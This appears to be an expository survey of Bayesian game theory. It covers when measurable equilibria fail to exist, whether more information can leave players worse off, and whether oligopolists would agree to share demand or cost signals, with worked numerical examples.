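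In 2003, Robert Simon published the first game without a measurable equilibrium. Simon and Tomkowicz (2018), in *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria*, describe it as a three-player game with many non-measurable equilibria. According to Hellman, Simon also reported that the game has approximate equilibria for any positive tolerance. Hellman's two-player game has none when the tolerance is small enough, at least if every type must be close to her best payoff.

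In this game, each type has a level (1, 2, 3 and so on) and an endless sequence of coin tosses. Types at odd levels belong to one player and types at even levels to the other. A type's payoff depends on her own action and on that of one type of the other player, her successor, who is one level higher and has the same sequence without its first toss. For example, a level-3 type with heads, tails, tails, … responds to the level-4 type with tails, tails, …. Most types also consider two other states possible, but their payoff there is 0 whatever anyone does. On a suitable scale, a type's expected payoffs are:

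| Her first toss | Her action | Successor goes up | Successor goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | Down | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tails | Up | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tails | Down | 1 | 0 |

A type with heads wants to match her successor, and is indifferent only if her successor goes up with probability 0.3. A type with tails wants to do the opposite of her successor, and is indifferent only if that probability is 0.7. Each successor has two types responding to her, one with heads and one with tails. She can make at most one of them indifferent, and only by randomising herself. The share of types who randomise at level 1 is therefore at most half the share at level 2, a quarter of the share at level 3, and so on, so it must be zero. The same argument applies at every level.

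Almost every type therefore takes a definite action, and changing any one toss in her sequence reverses it. If the tenth toss changes, the type nine levels up changes her action, and the change passes down the chain. An observer who knew a type's first million tosses would still think up and down equally likely, because the next toss could reverse the action. But if a measurable strategy gives each type a definite action, knowing enough of the early tosses makes the action nearly certain for almost every type, so no measurable strategy can behave this way.

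A contradiction still follows if each type may forgo up to 0.01. Whatever a successor does, at least one of the two types responding to her would lose 0.2 or more by taking the worse action, so that type can take it with probability at most 0.05. If the successor's own action is nearly definite, both types would lose that much, so the limit applies to both. Almost every type's action is then nearly definite, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

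### Why separate solutions cannot be joined

Hellman's game does have non-measurable equilibria. One type, her successor, everyone who responds to either of them, and so on form a countable set, and it is common knowledge that the players' types belong to it. Hellman chooses one type's action arbitrarily, and the rule about matching then determines the action of every other type in the set. Each such part of the game has two equilibria of this kind, and swapping up and down turns one into the other.

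To combine them into one strategy, we must choose one of the two equilibria in each of uncountably many parts. We can't do this by picking a representative type in each part and having her go up, because there is no measurable way to pick one. Two types at the same level belong to the same part exactly when their sequences differ in only finitely many tosses. A rule that sorts parts into groups can therefore use only features that stay the same when finitely many tosses change, such as the long-run frequency of heads. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, any measurable feature of this kind is the same for almost all sequences (the long-run frequency is one half), so we can't use it to tell the parts apart.

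Hellman and Levy's *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* gives a general test for whether measurable equilibria exist in games where each type considers only countably many states possible. If some measurable set contains exactly one state from each common-knowledge part of the state space, the equilibria of the parts can be combined into a measurable equilibrium, whatever the payoffs. If there is no such set, some beliefs and payoffs with the same common-knowledge parts give a game without even an approximate measurable equilibrium.

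For example, suppose the state is a number x. One player learns the size of x but not its sign, and the other learns the size of x + 1 but not its sign. Each part consists of a number, its negative, and every number that differs from either by an even whole number. The interval from 0 to 1 contains exactly one number from each part, so an equilibrium exists. Now add a third player who is told a number but thinks x may be some whole-number multiple or fraction of it. Each part now includes all numbers that differ from a given number by a rational number, and no measurable set contains exactly one number from each part.

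Accepting non-measurable equilibria, on the grounds that each type can still calculate her own payoff, doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. A game with only such equilibria is easily turned into one with none. Hellman and Levy do this by adding a player whose payoff depends on the average of the others' actions, which is undefined when their strategies aren't measurable. The published version of Hellman's *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (2014) also constructs a game with no equilibrium of any kind.

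### Games with no approximate equilibrium even ex ante

Hellman left open whether approximate equilibria could also fail to exist under the ex-ante condition, which allows large mistakes by rare types. Simon and Tomkowicz point out that Hellman's game does have approximate ex-ante equilibria. In the version above, the prior probability of a state's level halves with each step up. Suppose all types at levels 10, 20, 30 and so on go up. Everyone else can then choose a best reply after looking at no more than nine tosses, which makes the strategies measurable. The types who ignore their payoffs all belong to one player and have a total probability of about 0.003. None loses more than 0.3, so that player's average loss is below 0.001. Simon and Tomkowicz call such a group of types a firewall.

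In one three-player game, no small firewall works. In equilibrium, each type of the main player takes action 0 or 1 depending on whether the sum of a coin toss and the actions of two of her other types is even or odd. The other two players relay those actions. Since each type depends on two others, 1,024 types are ten steps from a given type and only 1,023 are closer, counting the type itself. A firewall would therefore need about as many types as it protects.

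Simon and Tomkowicz prove that if no player could gain more than 1/1000 on average, the even-or-odd rule would have to hold for at least 99.6 percent of types. If types were then grouped by any finite set of coin tosses, the less common action in each group would have a share of at least one third, averaged across groups. For a measurable strategy, this share must shrink towards zero as more tosses are used. The game therefore has no measurable equilibrium even at this tolerance, though it has non-measurable ones. Levy (2020), in *On games without approximate equilibria*, notes that their work also settled a question about ordinary games by showing that approximate equilibria can fail to exist even if payoffs are bounded and change continuously with each player's strategy separately.

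Some economists hoped to avoid such problems by using finitely additive probabilities, which only need to add up for finitely many events at a time and can be extended to sets that ordinary probabilities can't handle. Simon and Tomkowicz (2022), in *A measure theoretic paradox from a continuous colouring rule*, give a two-player game where this doesn't help if the extended probabilities have to respect the players' beliefs. In one case of their proof, the share of types taking a certain action is 0.3542 by one calculation and 0.3546 by another. Jacobovic and Solan's introduction correctly credits Hellman with the type-by-type failure and Simon and Tomkowicz with the ex-ante one, but a later passage swaps the two.

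### When one player knows everything another knows

Jacobovic and Solan prove that approximate equilibria exist when information is *nested*, meaning that the players can be ranked so that each knows everything the next one knows. Army officers of different ranks might be an example. With finitely many actions and finitely many possible payoff tables, they prove that an approximate Bayesian equilibrium exists for any positive tolerance. With compact action sets and continuous payoffs, they prove this only for the ex-ante condition, again under the standard assumption that payoffs have finite averages.

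When information is nested, one player (she) knows everything the other (he) knows, so she has no doubt about what he believes. His beliefs about the payoffs and about her beliefs then determine the rest of his hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. Jacobovic and Solan first round her belief about the payoffs to one of finitely many values. They then do the same with his joint belief about the payoffs and her rounded belief. The rounded game is finite, so it has an equilibrium, and they show that no type in the original game can gain much by deviating from it. The gain is at most the rounding error times the largest payoff times the number of action combinations. With payoffs no larger than 5, four action combinations and a rounding error of 0.001, it is at most 0.02.

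This covers cases that Milgrom and Weber's theorem excludes, such as a continuous signal that everyone sees. According to Jacobovic and Solan, nobody knows whether an exact equilibrium always exists, even for three players with finitely many actions, where two of them see a number between 0 and 1, the third sees nothing, and payoffs vary continuously with the number. The obvious approach is to take the limit of approximate equilibria as their tolerances shrink. But as in the strips example, the limit might require the two informed players to coordinate in a way that separate strategies can't reproduce.

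### Players without a common prior

Kojevnikov and Song extend Milgrom and Weber's condition to players who don't share a prior. Without a common prior there is no single distribution of types to test, so they require a benchmark distribution under which the state and all the types are independent. Every type must give probability zero to any event that has probability zero under the benchmark. They call this condition *absolute continuity of beliefs*. Such a benchmark always exists if the players have countably many types.

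It also exists in their example with normal distributions. Suppose a player whose number is 2 thinks that the other player's number is normally distributed around 1. The benchmark can be the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. If she thinks the variance of his number is 1, her density relative to the benchmark is about 1.65 when his number is 1 and 0.22 when it is −1. If she thinks the variance is 4, the densities are about 0.82 and 0.5. If the players disagree about the variance, they have no common prior, but the same benchmark still works for both.

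Kojevnikov and Song then construct a *surrogate game*. They draw types independently from the benchmark and multiply each player's payoffs by her densities, as in the investment game above. Standard theorems can now provide an ex-ante equilibrium, in which only a set of types with benchmark probability zero may still be making mistakes. Kojevnikov and Song let these types switch to a best reply. Nobody else's expected payoff changes, because every type gives probability zero to facing one of them. Every type now plays a best reply, so the result is a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game.

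This method proves that an equilibrium exists when payoffs are continuous in actions. It also covers some games with discontinuous payoffs, such as a quantity-setting duopoly where a firm pays a set-up cost if it produces anything. It doesn't cover Hellman's game, where each type assigns positive probability to one particular successor, because there are uncountably many successors and no benchmark can assign positive probability to all of them.

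### What the failures mean for applied work

Hellman presents these games as a warning to modellers, who often replace a large finite set of types with a continuum to make the mathematics easier. The continuous game may have no equilibrium, even though every finite game has one. Suppose we cut off Hellman's game at level 20 and have the types there go up. A level-1 type then goes up if there is an even number of tails in her first 19 tosses. If we add another level, the twentieth toss matters too, and half of the level-1 types reverse their actions. The same happens with each further level we add.

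Hellman's game still has no equilibrium after small changes to the payoffs or beliefs, but it would have one if the players could see only a fixed number of tosses. They would then have countably many types, and Milgrom and Weber's theorem would apply. Hellman and Levy make the same point about players who can measure a quantity only to finite accuracy.

Existence is less of a concern in most applied models because each player's signal contains independent noise with a density. If both players in the investment game also saw the exact oil price, their information would no longer be absolutely continuous. But the price would identify each common-knowledge part, so Hellman and Levy's result would still guarantee an equilibrium. Auctions need separate theorems because payoffs jump when bids tie.

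A modeller who uses the universal type space to avoid the hidden assumptions of a small set of types can lose the guarantee of an equilibrium. Kojevnikov and Song report that Amanda Friedenberg and Martin Meier used Hellman's example to construct a game with finitely many actions that has no equilibrium on the universal type space.

The problem of joining separate parts also affects common priors. In an example that Hellman and Levy discuss, the whole game has a common prior, but none of its common-knowledge parts does. Each part is a chain of states that is endless in both directions. At each state, one player can't distinguish it from the next state and the other can't distinguish it from the previous one, and they swap roles at each step. Each player thinks the two states she can't tell apart are equally likely, so a common prior for a single chain would have to give infinitely many states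 the same probability, which is impossible.

The players can then both expect to gain from a bet in every state of the chain. Let the stakes along the chain be …, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 3/2, 7/4, …, always rising but never reaching 2, with the players taking turns to pay. With the right order of turns, each player receives the larger of the two stakes she considers possible and pays the smaller. But no measurable bet covering the whole game gives both players an expected gain in every state, so after seeing their signals, the players would accept a bet that they couldn't have agreed on in advance.

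## Does more information make the players better off?

Free information never lowers a single decision-maker's expected utility, because she can always ignore it. In a game, it can leave a player worse off, because the other players may act differently if they know what she knows. In the investment game, making both signals public can cut the players' ex-ante expected utility by more than half, or leave it unchanged while some types gain and others lose.

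### One decision-maker

Suppose one investor faces the project from the investment game without a rival. The project pays 4 in the good state and −2 in the bad one, so without a signal she invests and her expected payoff is 1. With one signal, she invests after g, when the project is worth 2.5, and waits after b, so her expected payoff is 1.25. With two signals, she waits only if both are b. The project is worth 3.4 after two g's, which have probability 5/16, and 1 after one of each, which has probability 6/16. Her expected payoff is then 1.4375.

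Only an investor whose first signal was b gains from the second signal. She would otherwise have waited, but if the second signal is g, which has probability 3/8, she invests and her expected payoff is 1. An investor whose first signal was g would invest whatever the second signal is, so it is worth nothing to her.

Suppose a decision maker would choose some action based on what she knows now. After learning more, she can still choose it, and its expected payoff, averaged over everything she might learn, is the same as before. Choosing the best action after each piece of news cannot lower that average and may raise it. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives this general proof and describes the result as a simple case of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s.

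One source of information about a state is a *garbling* of another if someone who sees only the second source's signal can reproduce the first by adding noise. For example, if a signal is right with probability 3/4, reversing it at random a quarter of the time produces a garbling that is right with probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. By Blackwell's theorem, every decision-maker weakly prefers one source to another exactly when the other is a garbling of it, as *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) explains.

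Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. Suppose a cautious test always shows b in the bad state and shows b half the time in the good one, while a generous test always shows g in the good state and shows g half the time in the bad one. If investing pays 4 in the good state and −2 in the bad one, the investor expects 1.5 with the generous test and 1 with the cautious one. If the payoffs were 2 and −4, she would expect 0 with the generous test and 0.5 with the cautious one.

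### What changes when others respond

The proof holds fixed everything except the decision-maker's own action. In a game, the other players' actions also affect her payoff, and those actions may depend on what she knows. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* made this point in the 1970s about competitors who react to a firm's experiments.

*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) retells an example in which one player guesses the colour of a card aloud, and then a second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. If neither knows the colour, the second player does best by contradicting the first, and each expects $3. If both see the card before guessing, both name the true colour and each gets only $2.

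She would be worse off even if only she saw the card, as long as he knew she had seen it. He would copy her guess, and she would get $2 whether or not she told the truth. But if he didn't know, he would contradict her as before, and she would get $6 by naming the true colour.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that information should be valued by comparing the situations with and without it inside one larger game, rather than by comparing the equilibria of two separate games. Neyman proved that, in this larger game, a player can't be worse off in equilibrium when only that player gets better information.

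In the card game, suppose she sees the card with probability r, and he knows r but not whether she has seen the card. If she names the true colour whenever she knows it, he expects $3(1 − r) from contradicting her and $2 from copying her. So he contradicts her if r is below 1/3, and she gets $6 if she has seen the card and expects $3 if she hasn't. If r is above 1/3, he copies her and she gets $2 either way. Seeing the card never makes her worse off, but she can end up with less if he starts to think it more likely that she has seen it.

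Neyman's comparison is the right one for information that a player can acquire secretly. But if an oil company's rivals can watch it drill a test well, the company has to consider how they will respond, and it can do so by comparing the two separate games.

A player can also benefit from how others respond when she has more information. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study an outsider, the "maven", who has information relevant to a game but doesn't play in it. They ask which outcomes the maven can make the unique equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players, and use the answer to calculate what the information is worth.

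Suppose the players in the investment game have no signals, but an outside expert knows the state. If the expert tells only one player, and her rival knows this, she invests in the good state and waits in the bad one. Investing would give her rival 4 − 3 = 1 in the good state and −2 in the bad one, an average of −0.5, so he waits. She expects 2 and he gets nothing. If the expert tells both players, both invest in the good state and each expects 0.5. So a player would give up as much as 2 to be the only one told if she thinks the expert will otherwise tell only her rival.

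In this game, she wants him to know that she is informed. Suppose he was going to invest and she was going to wait. If the maven told her the state in secret, he would still invest, and her expected payoff from joining him in the good state would be 0.5. If he knew she had been told, he would stay out and her expected payoff would be 2.

### Making both signals public in the investment game

With private signals, each player invests only after g. If the signals are public, both players invest after two g's, which is worth 0.4 to each, and both wait after two b's. When the signals disagree, investing alone is worth 1, and the result depends on which of the three equilibria described earlier the players play.

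| Signals | What happens if they disagree | g-type expects | b-type expects | Ex-ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The g-type invests alone | 0.625 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Public | The holder of g invests alone | 0.625 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Public | The holder of b invests alone | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| Public | Each invests with probability 1/3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

A player who has seen g assigns probability 5/8 to both signals being g, and this case contributes 5/8 × 0.4 = 0.25 to her expected utility in every row. The rest depends on her payoff when the signals disagree, an event with probability 3/8 for either type. If she invests alone in that case, it adds 3/8 × 1 = 0.375. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, both players expect 0 when the signals disagree, so that case adds nothing.

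Making the signals public can hurt the players here because private signals help them coordinate. A player who has seen only b is too pessimistic to invest, so she leaves the project to a rival who has seen g. When the signals are public, she learns that he has seen g, thinks the states equally likely, and wants to invest if he stays out. In the mixed equilibrium, they sometimes both invest and sometimes both hold back, and this competition reduces their average profit to zero.

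The ex-ante value is the same in the first and third rows, so a player who hasn't yet seen her signal is indifferent between them. But if the signals become public and the holder of b invests, a g-type loses 0.375 and a b-type gains 0.375, so a g-type would object to the change and a b-type would welcome it. The two types are equally likely, so the gain and loss cancel out in the ex-ante average.

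With these payoffs, making the signals public can't raise the two players' combined payoff, though it could if the loss from investing together were 3.7. With private signals, a g-type would then still invest and expect about 0.19, although two g-types who both invest lose 0.3 each. With public signals, two g-types could avoid that loss by tossing a coin to decide which of them invests and earns 3.4. If the player with g invests when the signals differ, a g-type expects 5/8 × 1.7 + 3/8 × 1 = 1.4375, and a b-type still gets 0.

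Public information can also help or harm firms that choose quantities. *The value of public information in a Cournot duopoly* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2003) gives sufficient conditions for each case.

### Information that destroys insurance

Public information can also do harm if it arrives before people have agreed to share a risk. Suppose two farmers face a year that is equally likely to be wet or dry. One harvests 196 sacks of corn in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, and the other harvests the reverse. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks she ends up with. If they agree in advance to split the total, each gets 100 sacks and a utility of 10. If a perfect forecast comes out before they can agree, the farmer who is about to have 196 sacks won't share. Each then has a utility of 14 or 2, an average of 8, which is what she would get from 64 sacks for certain. Before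 the forecast, each farmer would therefore give up to 36 of her 100 sacks to keep it from coming out.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, found that public news can leave risk-averse people worse off in a competitive market. If the news comes out before they trade and they can't use it to change what they produce, it adds a risk to their wealth without increasing output. They would pay an outsider who knew the state of the world to keep quiet. The news does no harm if they have already traded away their risks.

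The forecast may still be worth having if it improves production. It would have to let each farmer grow about 23 more sacks, whatever the weather, to leave the farmers as well off as they would be with insurance. Their harvests would then be about 219 and 27 sacks, with utilities of 14.8 and 5.2, which average 10.

Hirshleifer's main concern was that people have too strong an incentive to acquire information privately. In one example, everyone has 100 units of corn now and will later have 200 in state a (probability 0.6) or 80 in state b. They can trade promises of corn that pay out in only one state. Someone who secretly learns that state a is coming can sell her 80 units of state-b corn at 0.5 each and buy about 133 more units of state-a corn at 0.3 each. The prospect of such information raises her expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if she can also speculate on the change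 in prices when the news becomes public. If everyone learned the state at once, prices would adjust immediately, everyone would keep what they had, and expected utility would remain 9.54.

A person in this market might therefore spend real resources on a forecast that only transfers wealth to her from others. But a discovery that improves production can be worth more than it costs, so Hirshleifer didn't conclude that people always do too much research. The usual argument that inventors have too little incentive to do research leaves out what they could earn by trading on their discoveries before others learn of them.

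### Games in which information always helps

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, better information for one player alone never harms her, even if her opponent knows that she has it. Her equilibrium payoff is the most she can guarantee herself whatever he does. With more information, she can still use the strategy that guaranteed that payoff. The card game isn't zero-sum. The players share $6 when they disagree and only $4 when they agree, so his copying her can hurt them both.

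Two situations are harder to compare when both players' information changes from one to the other. An information structure specifies what each player observes and how likely each combination of observations is in each state. Peski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, shows that structure I is at least as good for player 1 as structure J in every zero-sum game exactly when adding noise to player 1's signals in I can give the same structure as adding noise to player 2's signals in J. The condition is clearly sufficient, because noise in player 1's own signals can't help her and noise in player 2's signals can't hurt her.

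Information can also help everyone. Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, in *Positive value of information in games* (2003), consider games in which, given the players' information, one achievable combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. Some equilibrium gives them these payoffs, since nobody could gain by deviating. Players with more information can still do anything they could do with less, so no equilibrium with less information can give any of them a higher payoff than this. Blackwell's single decision-maker is a special case.

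The investment game meets this condition if investing together adds 1 to each player's payoff instead of subtracting 3. With public signals, both players invest unless both signals are b, and each expects a payoff of 5/16 × 4.4 + 6/16 × 2 = 2.125. With private signals, in the best equilibrium, both invest whatever signals they see, and each expects 2. The original game doesn't meet the condition because after two g's each player would like to be the only one to invest.

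Scarsini and colleagues show that their condition is also necessary in one sense. If a set of possible payoffs is described by finitely many corners and no single combination in it is best for everyone, then there is a game with those possible payoffs in which some player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. Even when the condition holds, the players may not reach the best equilibrium. For instance, Ann and Bob could end up at down and right, although both prefer up and left.

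### Ranking information by what it allows or rules out

Because information structures have no general ranking by payoffs, theorists have also compared them by the outcomes that players can reach. In *Comparison of information structures*, Gossner (1996) calls one structure richer than another if, in every game with compact action sets, it can produce every equilibrium outcome that the other can. The signals let players coordinate, as the weather did in the investment game. Gossner proves that a structure is richer exactly when the players can use it to "faithfully reproduce" the other structure's signals. In the paper's 1997 version, he adds that a richer structure can always make all the players at least as well off.

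Knowing everything that signals would convey is not enough to reproduce them faithfully. In the investment game with one good and one bad public signal, suppose a machine picks one of three plans with equal probability: only the first player invests, only the second invests, or neither does. It privately tells each player only her own part of the plan. A player told to wait thinks the other is equally likely to wait or invest. Investing would give her 1 if the other waits and −2 if the other invests, for an average of 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 2 = −0.5, so she obeys. A player told to invest also obeys, because she knows that the other will wait.

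If the players used a die they could both see instead of the machine, they could assign 1 and 2 to the first plan, 3 and 4 to the second, and 5 and 6 to the third. But after a 5 or 6, each would know that the other was going to wait and would want to invest. The players know more with the die than with the machine, but they can't carry out the same plan, because the machine keeps each player from knowing what the other will do.

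Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025), in *Comparison of Oracles*, compare "oracles", each of which gives the same information to every player. One oracle dominates another if it can match the other's equilibrium outcomes in every game. The conditions for dominance depend on whether the oracles' announcements can include random noise.

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, instead rank information by the outcomes it rules out. They consider every outcome that could occur if the players have certain signals and possibly others that the analyst doesn't know about. These outcomes are the Bayes correlated equilibria, which a later section explains. Giving the players more information to begin with can't add outcomes, because the extra signals can already provide any coordination the players need. It can remove some, because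 it is harder to get well-informed players to act against their interests.

*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) gives the example of a firm that loses 1 by investing in a bad state and gains 0.55 in a good one, with both states equally likely. With no information, the firm wouldn't invest. A government that wants investment, and can commit to a rule for what it tells the firm, can recommend investing whenever the state is good and 55 percent of the time when it is bad. The firm then expects exactly 0 from following the recommendation, so it is just willing to invest. If the firm also has its own signal that is right 90 percent of the time, the government can get it to invest in the bad state at most 15.5 percent of the time. A signal that is right only 60 percent of the time makes no difference, because neither result alone would lead the firm to invest.

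For several players, Bergemann and Morris use a condition they call individual sufficiency. Information structure A is individually sufficient for structure B if each player's signal in B is a noisy version of her signal in A, and the noise tells her nothing more about the state or the other players' signals. In the investment game, public signals are individually sufficient for private ones, because each player can recover her private signal by ignoring the other player's. If the loss from investing together is 3.7, no equilibrium with public signals has both players always investing after two g's, whatever else they might learn, because each would get −0.3 on average.

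Ruling out an outcome can help the players, as in that version of the investment game, where both would like to avoid the outcome that is removed. It can also hurt them. In the card game, letting both players see the card rules out the outcome that gave each of them an expected $3.

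## Would players agree to share signals before seeing them?

Many trade associations collect sales figures and forecasts from their members and send back the pooled results. Firms usually commit to joining before they know what their own figures will show. In such a *sharing agreement*, firms first promise to pass on their signals, then see them, and then compete. A firm has no signal when it decides whether to sign, so it compares its ex-ante expected profit with and without the agreement. Once the signals arrive, each firm acts on what it knows, so the competition stage must still be solved separately for each type. Çelik, Çavdar and Pazour (2026), in *Supply Chain Information Sharing among Competitors*, find each type's best quantities under every possible membership, then average over types to see which firms would join.

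Two firms that sell identical products and are unsure of demand would refuse an agreement to share signals before seeing them. They may accept one if they are unsure of their costs instead, if they compete on price, or if their products are different enough.

### The duopoly with private signals

Two firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂, which cost nothing to produce. The price is A − q₁ − q₂, where A is the strength of demand. Neither firm knows A, which has a normal distribution with mean m and variance V. Each firm sees a signal equal to A plus normal noise, which is independent across firms and has the same variance for both. Let t be V divided by the variance of a signal, so that t is 1 for an exact signal and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

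After seeing s₁, firm 1 estimates A as m + t(s₁ − m). This is also its estimate of firm 2's signal, because firm 2's noise is zero on average. Writing E[… | s₁] for an expected value given s₁, its conditional expected profit is

q₁ × (E[A | s₁] − q₁ − E[q₂ | s₁])

Setting the derivative with respect to q₁ to zero gives the best output for this type:

q₁ = (E[A | s₁] − E[q₂ | s₁]) / 2

Suppose firm 1 guesses that firm 2 produces a + b(s₂ − m). It then expects firm 2 to produce a + bt(s₁ − m), and its own best output is (m − a)/2 + [t(1 − b)/2](s₁ − m). Both firms follow the same rule if a = (m − a)/2 and b = t(1 − b)/2, which gives a = m/3 and b = t/(2 + t). The equilibrium strategy is therefore

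q = m/3 + [t/(2 + t)](s − m)

Li (1985), in *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing*, proves that there is no other equilibrium.

Let m be 90 and let V and the noise variance both be 225, so t = 1/2. Each firm then produces 30 + 0.2(s − 90). A firm that sees 110 estimates A at 100 and expects its rival to have seen 100 and to produce 32. Its best output is (100 − 32)/2 = 34.

In *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing*, Clarke (1983) criticised an earlier model by William Novshek and Hugo Sonnenschein in which each firm assumed that its rival's estimate matched its own. In that model, the firm that saw 110 would produce 100/3, or about 33.3. This is too little, because the firm should expect its rival's estimate to be only 95. Novshek and Sonnenschein had concluded that firms don't care whether they share information, but Clarke showed that this holds only when signals are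 exact or worthless.

At the best output, the expected price equals the firm's own output, so its conditional expected profit is q². For the firm that saw 110, this is 34² = 1,156. Averaging q² over all signals gives the ex-ante expected profit, which is the square of the average output plus the variance of output:

m²/9 + Vt/(2 + t)²

With these numbers it is 900 + 18 = 918.

The normal distribution makes the algebra easy but allows negative quantities and prices. Here a firm's output is negative only if its signal is below −60, which is seven standard deviations from the mean, and the price is negative about 0.1 percent of the time. The problem would be serious if demand varied much more. Lambert, Martini and Ostrovsky (2018), in *Quadratic Games*, note that other distributions can avoid it. Li requires only that the expected value of A be a linear function of the signals, which allows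 distributions where A and the signals are never negative. With such a distribution, the strategy above never gives a negative output, since even a firm that sees 0 produces 12. But the price can still be negative if A is below 24.

### Why the firms would refuse to pool

If the firms pool their signals, both estimate A as m + [2t/(1 + t)](s̄ − m), where s̄ is the average of the two signals. Each produces a third of this estimate, and each has an ex-ante expected profit of

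m²/9 + 2Vt/[9(1 + t)]

In the example this is about 916.7 under pooling, compared with 918 under secrecy. In general, the advantage of secrecy has the same sign as 9(1 + t) − 2(2 + t)², which equals (1 − t)(1 + 2t). So the firms prefer secrecy unless their signals are exact, in which case they have nothing to tell each other. At t = 1/2, V is multiplied by 0.080 under secrecy and by 0.074 under pooling.

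A firm's profit is A × q₁ − q₁² − q₁ × q₂. Average output is 30 in both cases, so the difference in expected profit comes from how outputs vary with demand and with each other.

| Contribution to expected profit | Private signals | Pooled signals |
|---|---|---|
| Producing more when demand is high | 45 | 50 |
| Variance of the firm's own output | −18 | −16.7 |
| Producing more when the rival does | −9 | −16.7 |
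| Total | 18 | 16.7 |

Pooling helps each firm match its output to demand, which raises the sum of the first two lines from 27 to 33.3. But the firms now always produce the same amount, so each produces more exactly when the other does. This costs each firm an extra 7.7, which is more than the gain of 6.3.

Clarke also considered firms whose signals differ in accuracy. A firm whose signal is much worse than its rival's can gain from pooling, but the rival then loses. The firm with the worse signal could offer to pay its rival, but it usually gains less than the rival loses. Clarke found that, with two firms, the gain can cover the loss only if t is above 0.96 for one of them and above 0.57 for the other. With three or more firms, pooling among all of them never raises their total profit.

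### One-sided promises and exchanges

In an exchange, a firm that withholds its signal doesn't receive the other firm's. A firm might instead promise to publish its signal whether or not its rival does the same. To see whether it would, we need to consider the case where only one firm discloses. In the duopoly, the disclosing firm responds to its own signal with a coefficient of 1/6 instead of 1/5, because it expects its rival to respond to that signal too. The table shows a firm's ex-ante expected profit.

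| | Rival keeps its signal secret | Rival discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its signal secret | 918 | 921.9 |
| Firm discloses | 912.5 | 916.7 |

A firm does better to keep its signal secret, whatever its rival does. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) lets firms choose how much of their signals to reveal and finds that the only equilibrium is to reveal nothing. Li reached the same result for any number of firms that must each reveal everything or nothing. When firms can reveal part of their signals, Li proved that total secrecy is the only equilibrium in which all firms act alike. Li also showed that secrecy makes less difference as signals become more precise or the number of firms grows. In a large market, the price under secrecy approaches the price that pooling would produce.

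The firms might want a binding agreement to exchange signals even when neither would disclose alone. In *Duopoly information equilibrium*, Vives (1984) studied firms whose products may differ. Suppose an extra unit of the rival's product lowers a firm's price by half as much as an extra unit of its own. With the same demand and signals as before, each firm expects a profit of 1,296 plus the following amounts.

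| | Rival keeps its signal secret | Rival discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its signal secret | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| Firm discloses | 18.0 | 24.0 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma because both would gain from pooling their signals, but each would rather receive the other's signal without giving its own. Kirby (1988) points out that pooling in Vives's model can therefore be profitable without being self-enforcing. A trade association can solve the problem by giving data only to members who contribute. Kirby also shows that steeply rising production costs have the same effect as product differentiation, because they limit how much a firm expands when it learns that demand is strong.

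### Competing on price, and private costs

Vives found that the answer reverses if firms selling substitutes set prices instead of quantities. A firm that learns demand is strong raises its price, which sends customers to its rival. Suppose each firm sells A minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Each firm then expects a profit of 3,600 plus 36.7 if both keep their signals secret, 3,600 plus 50 if it alone discloses, and 3,600 plus 66.7 if both disclose. For complementary products, such as printers and ink, Vives found that disclosure is best when firms set quantities and secrecy is best when they set prices.

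Private costs also change the answer. Suppose two firms sell identical products at a price of 120 − q₁ − q₂, and each has a cost per unit of 18 or 42. The costs are independent and equally likely, and each firm knows its own. If both keep their costs secret, a firm expects its rival to produce 30 on average, so it produces 36 if its cost is low and 24 if it is high. Before learning its cost, a firm has an expected profit of 936, the average of 36² and 24².

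If only one firm has promised to disclose its cost, that firm produces 38 when its cost is low and 22 when it is high, and its expected profit is 964. The rival produces less when it knows the firm's cost is low, which leaves the firm more of the market when its sales are most profitable. The rival produces more when the firm's cost is high, but the firm sells little then anyway. If both firms disclose, each expects a profit of 980. In the published version of the same work, Li reports that full revelation is the only equilibrium when the uncertainty is about something specific to each firm, such as its cost.

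### Raith's general model and a correction

By the early 1990s, the results seemed to depend on the details of each model. Raith's *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1996) presents a model that includes almost all the earlier ones as special cases. Currarini and Feri's survey, *Information sharing in oligopoly*, summarises the general explanation as two effects of disclosure. The first is that rivals learn more about their own profits. This helps the disclosing firm if firms respond to a rival's higher action by raising their own, as with prices, and hurts it if they respond by lowering theirs, as with quantities. The second is that rivals learn more about the disclosing firm's profits, which always helps that firm.

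In the private-cost example, only the second effect applies, because the firms' costs are independent. In the duopoly with uncertain demand, a rival that sees a firm's signal learns about its own profits as well as that firm's, and the loss from the first effect is larger.

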